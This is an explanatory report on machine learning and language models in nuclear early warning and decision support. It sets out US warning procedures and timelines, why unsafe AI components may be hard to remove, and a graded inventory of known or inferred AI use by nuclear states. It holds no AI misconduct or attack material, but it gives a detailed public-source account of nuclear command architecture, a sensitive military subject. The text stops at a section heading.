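# AI in nuclear early warning and decision support: why unsafe automation is hard to remove

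## How a nuclear attack warning is made and checked

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers, links and procedures that leaders of a nuclear-armed state use to learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. Early warning means detecting a missile launch or a nuclear explosion and reporting it before impact. Decision support means software that sorts or summarises information, or recommends actions, for the people who decide. Computers have done much of this work since the Cold War. Nuclear-armed states are now adding machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from written rules. This includes language models, which learn from text and then answer, summarise and plan in words.

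An AI component added to a nuclear warning system, meaning one AI model together with the software that supplies its input and passes on its output, may prove unsafe after it enters service. By then, other software may depend on it and crews may be out of practice at working without it, so removing it could create new risks. No public record describes a case in which operators found such a component unsafe and could not remove it. The reasons to expect this problem come from theory, calculation, experiments, the history of older warning computers, and one large removal of commercial AI from US classified systems in 2026.

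This section uses the American warning system as its example because it is the best documented. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a system of more than 250 satellites, radars, command posts and links, built up over decades without a single design. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), Russia's system is similarly large and old, China's is simpler and has no Cold War hardware to retrofit, and India and Pakistan keep theirs small and centralised.

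### From launch to the president

A ballistic missile's engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, and satellites can detect the hot exhaust in infrared. The US Space Force watches for it mainly with the Space-Based Infrared System, whose satellites have been launched since 2011. They send their data through relay stations to a Mission Control Station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron analyses and validates the data there before passing them on, according to Space Operations Command's directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022). A full backup station is at another Colorado base, and a third, hardened station exists for use during a nuclear war.

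Satellites start the process automatically by comparing what they detect with the recorded heat signatures of earlier missiles, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground produce similar signatures, so the system has to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections. The senators called that balance a continuing problem.

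Once the engines burn out, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom take over and track the missile itself. A network called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment gathers the satellite and radar reports for the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command. NORAD's commander judges whether an attack on the continent is under way.

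When the data look threatening or ambiguous, the command posts confer. In 1980 they had three levels of conference. The lowest, the missile display conference, linked the duty officers at four command posts. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, plus 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 reached the second level, among them a decaying rocket body and a faulty computer chip. Nobody had ever convened the third. The conferences now have different names, and current counts are not public, but the old figures give an idea of the daily work, which was almost entirely ruling out threats.

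Outsiders can only estimate how fast these steps would have to go in a real attack. In October 2019, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of US launch procedures, drew up a minute-by-minute schedule for a Russian launch. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) puts the satellite's detection of the plume at one minute after launch. By minute 4, the warning teams at NORAD and at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear deterrence, must report their confidence in the threat as none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, staff call the president between minutes 4 and 9, and the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options by minute 10. The radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. To launch US land-based missiles before the first warheads arrive at around minute 27, the president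 must decide by about minute 17.

That leaves about seven minutes for the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces reports analysts' estimates of less than ten minutes. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* estimates two or three minutes at best, because it allots more of the half hour to confirming that the attack is real. Missiles from submarines near the coast might arrive in half the time, and Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably escape detection.

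In Blair's schedule, the president is on the phone before any radar has detected anything. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Both may be right if "alert" means a confirmed warning and the early call conveys a provisional one. But on Blair's timings, a mistaken satellite report could occupy the president for one to eleven minutes before radar data could show it was wrong. A component that affects only the first, infrared stage can therefore still affect what the president is told.

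### Detection, discrimination, notification

The fullest public description of the procedures is Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16, a 111-page document from September 2011, now public with redactions. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* ("NUDET" means nuclear detonation). He warns that newer orders may have superseded the instruction but considers its main architecture still relevant. Some of it is certainly dated, since by 2022 Space Operations Command was sending sensor data to warning centres under US Space Command, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on Strategic Command, became a separate command in 2018.

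SI 534-16 divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out an event, such as a launch, from known satellites and from background noise like aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means using features such as location and direction to work out whether the event threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means sending the result to command centres, by computer or voice, with enough detail about who, what, when and where to support a decision.

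Each role has a rate of anomalous reports tied to how well it performs. According to the instruction, this relationship is adjustable, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". In detection, for example, software might score every infrared event by how much it resembles a missile and report those above a threshold. A higher threshold lets through fewer sun glints but misses more real launches. A better sensor or classifier can reduce both errors. But as long as a few harmless events score higher than a few real launches, no threshold separates the two groups completely, whether the scores come from a neural network or a rule written in 1975.

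The same instruction repeatedly requires warning to be "unambiguous". Hayes finds this misleading, if not delusional, as a basis for designing systems and making decisions, since real information usually arrives degraded. The criticism is fair, but the procedures do plan for error. A theatre warning unit that issues a false report must cancel it immediately, and if a fault keeps generating false data, the unit must, if necessary, disable its own dissemination systems until someone corrects the fault. Radar and satellite units can pass their data by voice if the data lines or the central computers fail. Review and control boards strictly control changes to the architecture. In 2011, then, the written rules already provided for switching off a faulty reporting channel and continuing by other means. How far those other means would go is harder to say, because the redactions cover what crews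 would do if both main processing stations were lost.

### Two kinds of sensor

The main protection against false alarms is dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 defines it as drawing on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. An infrared sensor can mistake a hot object for a missile, and a radar can mistake a piece of space debris for a warhead, but the two are unlikely to make matching mistakes at the same time. Space Operations Command says that the infrared satellites cannot provide unambiguous strategic warning by themselves.

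Requiring two sensors to confirm an attack can make a false alarm much less likely, but it makes a missed attack slightly more likely. As an invented example, if each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of a false report in some period, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both report falsely is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. But if each sensor detects 99 real attacks in 100, both will detect only about 98.

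The two false-alarm probabilities can be multiplied only if the causes of the false alarms are unrelated. If the same software processes both data streams and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making harmless data look like an attack in both, the joint chance is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times higher than before, even if the sensors work on different physical principles. In June 1980 the faulty chip was downstream of every sensor, and crews could recognise its output as false partly because they also had displays fed directly by the satellites and a radar. An AI component's place in the chain therefore matters as much as its accuracy. A component that uses only infrared data leaves the radar check intact, but one that merges infrared and radar data into a single assessment may weaken that check, even if it is more accurate on average than either sensor.

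Sensor coverage is also incomplete. SI 534-16 rates a sensor system green when it covers at least 75 percent of a defined threat area, so even with a green rating, a launch from some places might be detected by only one kind of sensor.

### Why theatre warning tolerates more false alarms

Everything so far concerns strategic warning, which covers attacks on North America. Theatre warning is for forces and allies overseas who are threatened by shorter-range missiles. Because these missiles arrive so quickly, theatre commanders have adopted what SI 534-16 calls "assured" warning, in which they prioritize the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accept that more reports will be false.

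This trade-off makes sense given how people use the warning. A U.S. Strategic Command fact sheet lists responses that include intercepting the missile and evacuating buildings in the threatened area. A false alarm might waste an interceptor or send people to shelters unnecessarily, but that does little harm compared with an unwarned strike on a barracks. A false strategic warning may contribute to a decision to launch nuclear weapons, which cannot be recalled. The rules for releasing a report reflect the same preference for speed. In peacetime a theatre operator must take two separate actions to send a missile report, so that one is not sent by accident, but in a crisis or war the site commander may reduce this to one.

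Theatre and strategic warning start from the same equipment. According to Hayes, the theatre network is formally separate from the strategic one, but the Mission Control Station serves both, sending theatre data down one set of communication lines and strategic data down another. If engineers installed a classifier there and tuned it for the speed theatre warning needs, its output would also feed into strategic warning unless they deliberately kept the two paths apart. Software at this stage does change. In September 2025, Space Operations Command accepted new data-processing software at Buckley as part of FORGE, a programme that will support both the current infrared satellites and their successors.

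The workload on the shared system varies widely. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at Buckley, compared with the hundreds that belligerents may fire in a day during a war like the one in Ukraine. He worries that the system, now centralised, could pass on and amplify an error from a regional conflict, whereas the looser arrangements of the 1980s might have reduced its effect. This is his impression from reading the procedures, and he has no example of it happening.

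### Rules, learned models and language models

The common claim that AI has been part of nuclear warning for decades is true of rule-based automation, in which programmers specify what the software should do: compare a signature with a list, compute an impact point from a track, or raise an alert above a set value. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that early-warning systems rely on rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. Planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can inspect and predict.

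With machine learning, engineers choose examples and a training method, and the software's behaviour follows from these. A trained network with fixed settings can be deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same output for the same input, although machine learning is usually contrasted with deterministic systems. It differs from rule-based software in that it may contain no readable rule to check. An engineer who finds a mistake in a rule can correct that line, but correcting a learned model usually means retraining it, which can change its answers to other inputs.

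Language models add a further difficulty because their output is prose, and errors in prose are harder to measure than a ten-kilometre error in a radar track. A summary can report every fact correctly and still mislead by its emphasis or by leaving out an important doubt.

| Step in the chain | Rule-based automation | Where machine learning could sit | Where a language model could sit |
|---|---|---|---|
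| Satellite detection | Comparison with stored heat signatures | Recognition of faint or unfamiliar launches | No obvious role |
| Radar tracking | Calculation of trajectory and impact point | Telling warheads from decoys | No obvious role |
| Assessment at NORAD | Matching of reports, alerts at preset thresholds | Fusion of many sensors into one estimate | Summaries of intelligence and diplomatic reports |
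| Conference and briefing | Displays, preplanned options | Forecasts, simulation and ranking of options | Briefing notes, answers to questions, suggested courses of action |

The first column describes established practice. The other two list possibilities, several of which Saltini and colleagues discuss, and are not evidence that any state has installed such systems. The possible roles for language models come towards the end of the chain, when there is least time left to check them. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy requires a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. That rules out software that launches weapons by itself, but leaves largely open how software may shape what the human sees.

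### What counts as unsafe

In the rest of this report, a component is unsafe if it raises the chance of a false alarm, a missed attack or a misinformed decision above the level the responsible authorities accepted, or if nobody can establish how it affects those chances.

Every part of the warning chain can make errors, so automation counts as unsafe only when its errors exceed the level accepted for its mission. That level varies, so the same classifier might be safe in theatre warning and unsafe in strategic warning. The definition includes missed attacks because the easiest way to cut false alarms is to report less. It lists misinformed decisions separately because a briefing tool can give a president the wrong picture in the few minutes available, even if it doesn't affect detection.

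The last clause is the most demanding, and someone could object that it condemns too much, since no one can fully test any warning system against a real nuclear attack. It is there because, without it, ignorance about a component would count as evidence that the component is safe. Operators of most software can learn from its failures in use, but a single failure in a nuclear warning system could be catastrophic. Even if a component is unsafe, crews should not necessarily switch it off the same day. If the older system or manual procedure that would replace it has decayed, the warning chain may be worse without the component.

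## Finding out where AI is already used, state by state

No one can judge whether an AI component is unsafe without knowing that it exists. A commander can ask for the system's configuration records, but legislators without clearance, allied governments, journalists and researchers must rely on what officials and companies choose to publish, such as testimony, budget requests, contract awards, calls for proposals and press releases.

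This material varies in what it can prove. A budget request shows what a military service wants to fund, but the legislature may refuse the money. A call for proposals shows that a government wants a product it does not yet have. Suppliers sometimes give the first public description of a component, but they have a commercial reason to call ordinary software AI. The strongest evidence outsiders are likely to get is a notice of operational acceptance, which means users have approved a system for real operations. Even that notice may not list what the system contains.

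Each AI component gets one of four grades, depending on the evidence for it. A component is fielded if its users have accepted it or officials describe them using it. It is in development if a contractor or government team is building it for a named system, and announced if there is only a statement of intent, a budget request or a call for proposals. It is inferred if outsiders have deduced its existence from related facts or secondary reports. The grade should apply to the AI rather than the system around it, because a system can be in daily use while the only evidence that it contains machine learning is one sentence from the company that sold it.

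### Learned software for the infrared satellites

The best-documented American example inside the warning chain is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, a project that won a 2022 staff competition at Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying organisation. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that Space Force crews were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software would use dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. A proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks found that it could cut the false ones by 80 percent without discarding any real event.

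Taken literally, these figures imply five or six real events a month. After an 80 percent cut, crews would still see about 1,300 false tracks a month, or 240 for every real one, and would still spend nearly all their time ruling them out. The figures are hard to reconcile with Hayes's figure of six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at Buckley. Perhaps "events" means only the tracks that need a person's judgement. Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real launches, and if there were few, the study would provide little evidence of how often the software misses one.

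Public descriptions differ on what the software does with a track it classifies as false. Sodders describes reducing the number of false events "presented to operators". But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that it would still show a doubtful track, with a note that it does not look like a real missile, and let the operator decide. Labelling tracks this way lets the operator catch a real launch that the software has misclassified, but leaves just as many tracks to check, whereas if the software hides them, nobody downstream can catch the mistake. Someone overseeing the project would need to know which version the Space Force ordered.

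The Space Force expected to accept the software between January and March 2025, but neither it nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced the acceptance. The project may be late or cancelled, the software may be in service without publicity, or newer software may have absorbed it. The safest grade is "in development", with a note that the last public confirmation dates from January 2024. An outsider who searched only for large budget lines might have missed the project. Its budget was $5.4 million, of which $3 million was prize money, and its leader, Anita McCorvey, said she was glad to avoid the Pentagon's normal budget cycle.

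The newer software is FORGE, the data-processing system that the Space Force accepted at Buckley in September 2025. Its developer, SciTec (2025), announced that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this makes the system more sensitive, detecting stealthier threats sooner and tracking them longer. Space Operations Command confirmed that the 11th Space Warning Squadron had accepted the software and credited it with better speed and accuracy. *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, a longer official account by Sodders, describes FORGE's four parts without mentioning AI. Official sources therefore confirm that FORGE is in use, but the evidence that it uses machine learning comes only from its supplier. SciTec should know what is in its own software, but "throughout the stack" could describe a neural network that decides which hot spots are missiles or a minor tool that cleans up images, and these would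 carry very different risks.

FORGE was first used operationally at a centre in Buckley that provides theatre-level battlespace awareness and technical intelligence. Sodders reports that by early 2027 FORGE will also support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron. If SciTec's description is right, machine learning is moving from theatre warning to strategic warning, where false reports are much less acceptable.

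The Space Force also plans to bring ground radar data into FORGE. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, who manages the ground system, described matching a satellite detection with radar data in the same software. This could give operators better tracks, but it would also create the kind of shared processing that can weaken dual phenomenology.

Entries like this one go out of date quickly. SciTec promised four more major deliveries within 24 months of its October 2025 announcement, with continuous smaller improvements between them. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who runs the FORGE programme, told Sodders that "by design we should never be done". An inventory that records only "FORGE, fielded" could stay accurate for years while the models in FORGE change several times, so each entry needs a version and a date. The supplier's name may change too, since SciTec announced in October 2025 that Firefly Aerospace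 intended to buy it.

### Maven and the headquarters that judge an attack

AI can also reach nuclear warning through general military software. The most important example is Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor.

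Users see a shared map that draws on drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box. On the same screen, a user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Language models (Anthropic's Claude until 2026) answer questions and suggest courses of action. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 people.

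The Joint Staff, the combatant commands and parts of the intelligence agencies use Maven. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for fiscal year 2027.

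General Gregory Guillot commands both NORAD and US Northern Command, which defends the homeland. In August 2024 he said Northern Command was moving to Maven and would probably finish that autumn, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. He wanted to share live data and orders with other commands instantly. Since then, the contractor Agile Defense has won an agreement worth up to $100 million to train and support Maven users at both commands. Its specialists will help operators build AI workflows during missions, according to Military Aerospace's *Agile Defense to prototype embedded AI engineering model for NORAD, USNORTHCOM*.

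Maven is therefore deployed at the headquarters whose commander judges whether North America is under attack. These accounts do not describe anyone using it to assess missile warnings, but it could still affect the commander's judgement without any electronic link to the warning system. An officer who receives an ambiguous missile report will want to know what else is happening. If Maven has just displayed a summary suggesting that Russian bombers are dispersing, the report will look more credible. This is an inference about how people work, and no public record confirms it.

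Official silence is weak evidence that a component is absent. *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (Guillot, 2026), submitted to the Senate Armed Services Committee, covers NORAD's duty to provide warning and attack assessment, along with fighter patrols, drones, wildfires and hurricanes. It does not mention Maven or AI, though Guillot had publicly announced the move to Maven 19 months earlier.

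The Air Force has requested $39.2 million in fiscal year 2027 for a new line of experiments at NORAD and Northern Command. Forecast International's *NORAD's Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026) traces the request to plans for upgraded data centres and AI that would draft operation plans, summarise intelligence and fuse sensor feeds into dashboards and alerts. The Air Force's examples are border monitoring, trafficking and "domain awareness", a broad term for knowing what is moving in the air, at sea and in space. Because this is a funding request, it counts as announced. It is unclear whether the dashboards would display missile warnings.

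### Plans for faster fusion of sensor data

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for AI that would turn scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports. It would display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two, and issue alerts with confidence scores.

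Those alerts could go to an analyst who approves each one, to a person who only supervises, or into fully automated workflows. Machine-to-machine links would also send the output directly to command-and-control software. So far the system has only been announced, in a call for proposals that closed on 24 September. It is not specifically nuclear, but it would cover some of the same threats as strategic warning. Warning teams working to Blair's four-minute deadline might find it hard to ignore a confidence score that a machine had produced two seconds after the data arrived.

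Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, belongs in the inventory with a lower grade, "inferred". Guillot describes it as a layered system that will join sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space. Northern Command develops its operational requirements and set up a task force for it in January 2026. Its designers will probably use machine learning because they must combine data from many sensors and operators will have little time to assign interceptors. This inference is based on what the system must do rather than on any description of its software.

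US Strategic Command stated in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "integral" to its mission. Congress and the public can learn from this that the command is committed to the technology, but not which of its systems use it. The command could say the same if it used AI only for network defence and maintenance schedules.

### Why general platforms are harder to oversee

FORGE and Maven may both influence what a president hears about an attack, but they come under different rules. FORGE processes missile-warning data, so an overseer who asks for a list of AI systems in nuclear early warning should find it there. Maven was built for conventional operations, so the list may omit it even if everyone in the command post is using it.

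Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, points out that the United States promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force. She expects this to cause difficulty for platforms that serve both. The Pentagon might approve a summarising tool under the conventional standard, and then nobody would have to review it again when nuclear staff began to rely on it. The American human-in-the-loop rule, set out in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, extends to "informing" a nuclear decision, so it may cover any such tool, whatever its origin. But someone still has to notice that the tool has become critical, which is difficult if staff come to rely on it gradually, through habit.

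The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports a similar concern from participants in a February 2025 workshop. They argued that because conventional and nuclear forces share systems, people could use AI analyses for unintended purposes even if the AI behaved normally. They also knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. An overseer therefore needs one list of the nuclear system's own components and another of the outside products its staff consult.

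Saalman's survey covers all nuclear-related equipment, which makes the search much wider. For the United States, she lists areas where AI "may have been and are being integrated", including diagnostics for the NC3 weapon system, maintenance and planning for the B-52 bomber, and OpenAI models at the national laboratories. Many of these uses have little to do with warning. A maintenance model that wrongly predicts a worn engine part may ground a bomber, but it will not cause a false warning of a missile attack.

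### China

China publishes less about its nuclear command system than the United States does, so most of what outsiders know comes from secondary sources. Saalman cites a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. According to the report, nuclear orders would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission to launch units, bypassing the commands that run conventional campaigns. The report also describes China's work on early-warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars for low-flying cruise missiles. Theatre command posts would collect and analyse the data from these systems.

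In her summary, Saalman lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that already use AI for decision-making and situational awareness. She bases the survey partly on technical, media and industry reports because official documents are vague. She is more tentative about the command system, writing that AI would "ostensibly" help the missile forces sift data and pass on timely information. Because there is no official description or acceptance notice, the use of AI in Chinese early warning is best graded as inferred, though the inference is stronger than for most other states.

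Some Chinese academics have shown interest in the idea. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could reassure mutually distrustful states by giving their leaders more credible information. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Other Chinese experts worry about escalation and weaker deterrence. These papers show what specialists are debating, which may be a poor guide to what the armed forces have bought.

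China's nuclear posture makes the question more pressing. The US Defense Department's annual reports on Chinese forces describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. China's white paper of November 2025 repeats its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and also describes efforts to build strategic early warning and rapid response capabilities. Launching on warning is compatible with that pledge, provided that the attack is real. A state can survive a false alarm from its classifier if it waits for the first explosion, but may not if it launches on warning. A component that was acceptable under China's older posture could therefore become unsafe under the new one, even if its code stays the same.

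### Russia and Perimeter

Russia watches for American missiles with infrared satellites and large ground radars. It began launching its current generation of warning satellites in 2015 and has built a series of new radars since the 2000s, so its engineers have had opportunities to add machine learning to the processing. It is not publicly established whether they have. Any entry listing machine learning in these systems is therefore a weak inference, because new hardware can run old kinds of software.

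The Russian system people most often mention in discussions of AI is Perimeter, sometimes called the Dead Hand. The Soviet Union brought it into service in 1985 so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Blair described it to Western readers in 1993, and former Soviet officers have since added details. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. It would then check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory with light, radiation and seismic sensors, and check whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it found explosions and no working links, authority to launch would pass to a small duty crew in a protected bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

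Perimeter is semi-automatic because machinery checks the conditions, while people switch it on beforehand and launch the rockets at the end. Nothing in these accounts requires machine learning. The conditions can be written as a simple rule that passes authority to the crew if the sensors report explosions and the links are dead. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, so the automation is fielded, but any AI inside it is only inferred. Since Perimeter detects explosions rather than approaching missiles, a false alarm from a radar would not satisfy its conditions. Replacing the explosion sensors' simple thresholds with a learned model would be a significant change, and outsiders would probably not hear of it.

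### The smaller arsenals

Britain and France have less need for rapid warning because each keeps at least one nuclear-armed submarine hidden at sea and could retaliate after an attack. Britain hosts one of the radars in the American network and relies on American satellite data, so an AI component at Buckley could affect British warning even if Britain installed none itself. Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence commits it to human political control of nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems. That wording allows for such use but is not evidence of it. France tested two experimental warning satellites between 2009 and 2011 and has also drawn on American data. Both countries belong to NATO, whose own version of Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to NATO (2026). As in the United States, Maven is a general military platform,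 and NATO's adoption of it does not show that British or French nuclear staff use it.

For India, Saalman finds signs of AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni and Prithvi, in a management system for warships and in threat-pattern analysis. Official Indian publications mostly discuss border security, drones and conventional warfare. None of this technology is part of a nuclear warning system, though some of it could later be used in one.

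There is even less evidence about Pakistan, and the best-known claim about AI and its nuclear forces is about software used to monitor them from outside the country. The American company Rhombus Power says it helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. If true, this is an example of AI preventing a false alarm, but the company is the only source for the claim. Missiles would take only minutes to fly between the two countries, so either government would have a reason to want faster warning and little time to check it.

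Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it publishes nothing about how it would command them. Its forces reportedly use AI to select conventional targets, which shows technical skill but is not evidence about nuclear warning. North Korea has no known early-warning satellites. A law it adopted in 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Outsiders cannot tell whether this means a machine like Perimeter or standing orders to officers.

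The table is current as of December 2026. "Inside" means part of the warning chain, and "beside" means a general platform or programme whose output may reach people in that chain.

| State | AI component | Position | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | False-track reduction for infrared satellites | Inside | In development; outcome unannounced |
| United States | Machine learning in FORGE | Inside | Fielded, on the supplier's word |
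| United States | Maven at NORAD and Northern Command | Beside | Fielded |
| United States | AI dashboards for NORAD and Northern Command | Beside | Announced |
| United States | Defense Innovation Unit's threat-fusion software | Beside | Announced |
| United States | AI in Golden Dome | Beside | Inferred |
| China | AI in early-warning radars and platforms | Inside | Inferred |
| Russia | Machine learning in satellites, radars or Perimeter | Inside | Inferred, weakly |
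| Britain and France | NATO's version of Maven | Beside | Fielded by NATO; no known nuclear use |
| India | AI in missile production and ship management | Outside warning | Reported in secondary sources |
| Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | None identified | – | Too little evidence to grade |

The American rows are the longest partly because the United States publishes the most. Saalman, who compares three countries, reaches a similar view and ranks China "a distant second" in official coverage. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to which state has gone furthest in adopting AI.

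### How fast is it happening?

Specialists disagree about how quickly AI is entering nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told the national security magazine War on the Rocks in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said some work continues, such as cybersecurity for NC3, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. The Federation of American Scientists, however, reported that participants in its workshop broadly agreed that AI is already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing. In June 2026, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argued from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that the AI used in the war with Iran is coming to the nuclear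 arsenal.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AI, because the workshop's definition was broad enough to include programmed rules. The federation says the United States uses this classic AI to fuse data from several command centres, is "likely exploring" machine learning, and may or may not be considering generative models. It also concludes that the American system is not ready for rapid AI adoption, because much of it is too old to support the software. The workshop is therefore closer to Scharre and Depp on the pace of machine learning than its statement about existing integration suggests.

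The New Republic mostly covers a different activity, "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before launch through cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on the launchers. AI could help by predicting when an adversary is about to launch. The magazine's main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract and, according to 2024 reporting, tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate. The accuracy rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since a program that forecast "no nuclear attack tomorrow" every day would have been right every time so far. These contracts show that governments buy predictions, but not whether any are used in early warning. The predictions still matter for nuclear decisions,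 because a leader told to expect an attack will probably find a false alarm more believable.

AI is entering nuclear early warning even though Scharre and Depp are probably right that it is a low priority there. The false-track project had a budget of $5.4 million, while the Pentagon wants $2.3 billion in a single year for Maven and its companion. FORGE replaced old software in the part of the chain closest to the satellites, and its supplier reports machine learning in it, only three months after the federation published its view that the system was not ready. Maven reached NORAD as part of an effort to share data among all the commands. Modernisation is also removing the old equipment that the workshop identified as an obstacle.

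## Deciding which tasks to give to AI

The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no agreed American metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. Criteria that could help appear in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* by Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher on technology and national security. He lists six conditions that make an AI application in a nuclear setting less risky: mistakes have small consequences, companies already pursue something similar, people have time to review the output, they can compare it with a known truth, the rest of the system works without the AI, and an independent mechanism can limit the damage if the AI fails. Lin does not weigh these conditions against each other, but he argues that an application makes more sense as it meets more of them.

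Simply counting how many conditions a task meets gives too little weight to whether the system works without the AI. The other conditions help people estimate, before a component enters service, how often it will fail and how much harm it will do. If those estimates are wrong, operators can respond only if the system works without the component.

### More time, or false confidence?

Many people who favour AI in early warning see it as a way to make nuclear war less likely. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview with two former US officials, Chris McGuire said that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" and would greatly benefit early warning. Pranay Vaddi, who oversaw arms control at the National Security Council, argued that faster detection could give a president more time, and that an AI model might combine intelligence minutes sooner than people can, and perhaps more accurately.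 Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that leaders could use the extra time to de-escalate. In the 2024 article they revisited for War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp saw both opportunities and risks.

The best public evidence for these benefits is the proof-of-concept study of the false-track software. The claim about time is harder to support. In Blair's schedule, the warning teams have three minutes between the satellites' detection and their first report, so even software that assessed the data instantly would save only those three minutes. That would matter to a president who has about seven minutes to decide, but the radars would not detect the missiles any sooner, so the president would spend the extra time waiting for confirmation. Governments might also use the speed to respond sooner. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins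 (2025) warns of such a rush and recommends using AI to give leaders more time instead.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is more worried that AI in and around the nuclear system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. He is a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, so he has no general objection to military AI. He warns that an error in one model can spread through connected systems. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they see, and in a real crisis they may have no time to ask. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI, such as language models, in assessments that support nuclear options.

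Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That is hard to reconcile with the supplier's account of FORGE, which the Space Force accepted the same month. But his main argument does not depend on this claim and is compatible with much of what McGuire and Vaddi say. A component could improve the information leaders receive on average and still leave them less able to recognise when that information is wrong.

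### Tasks in order of consequence

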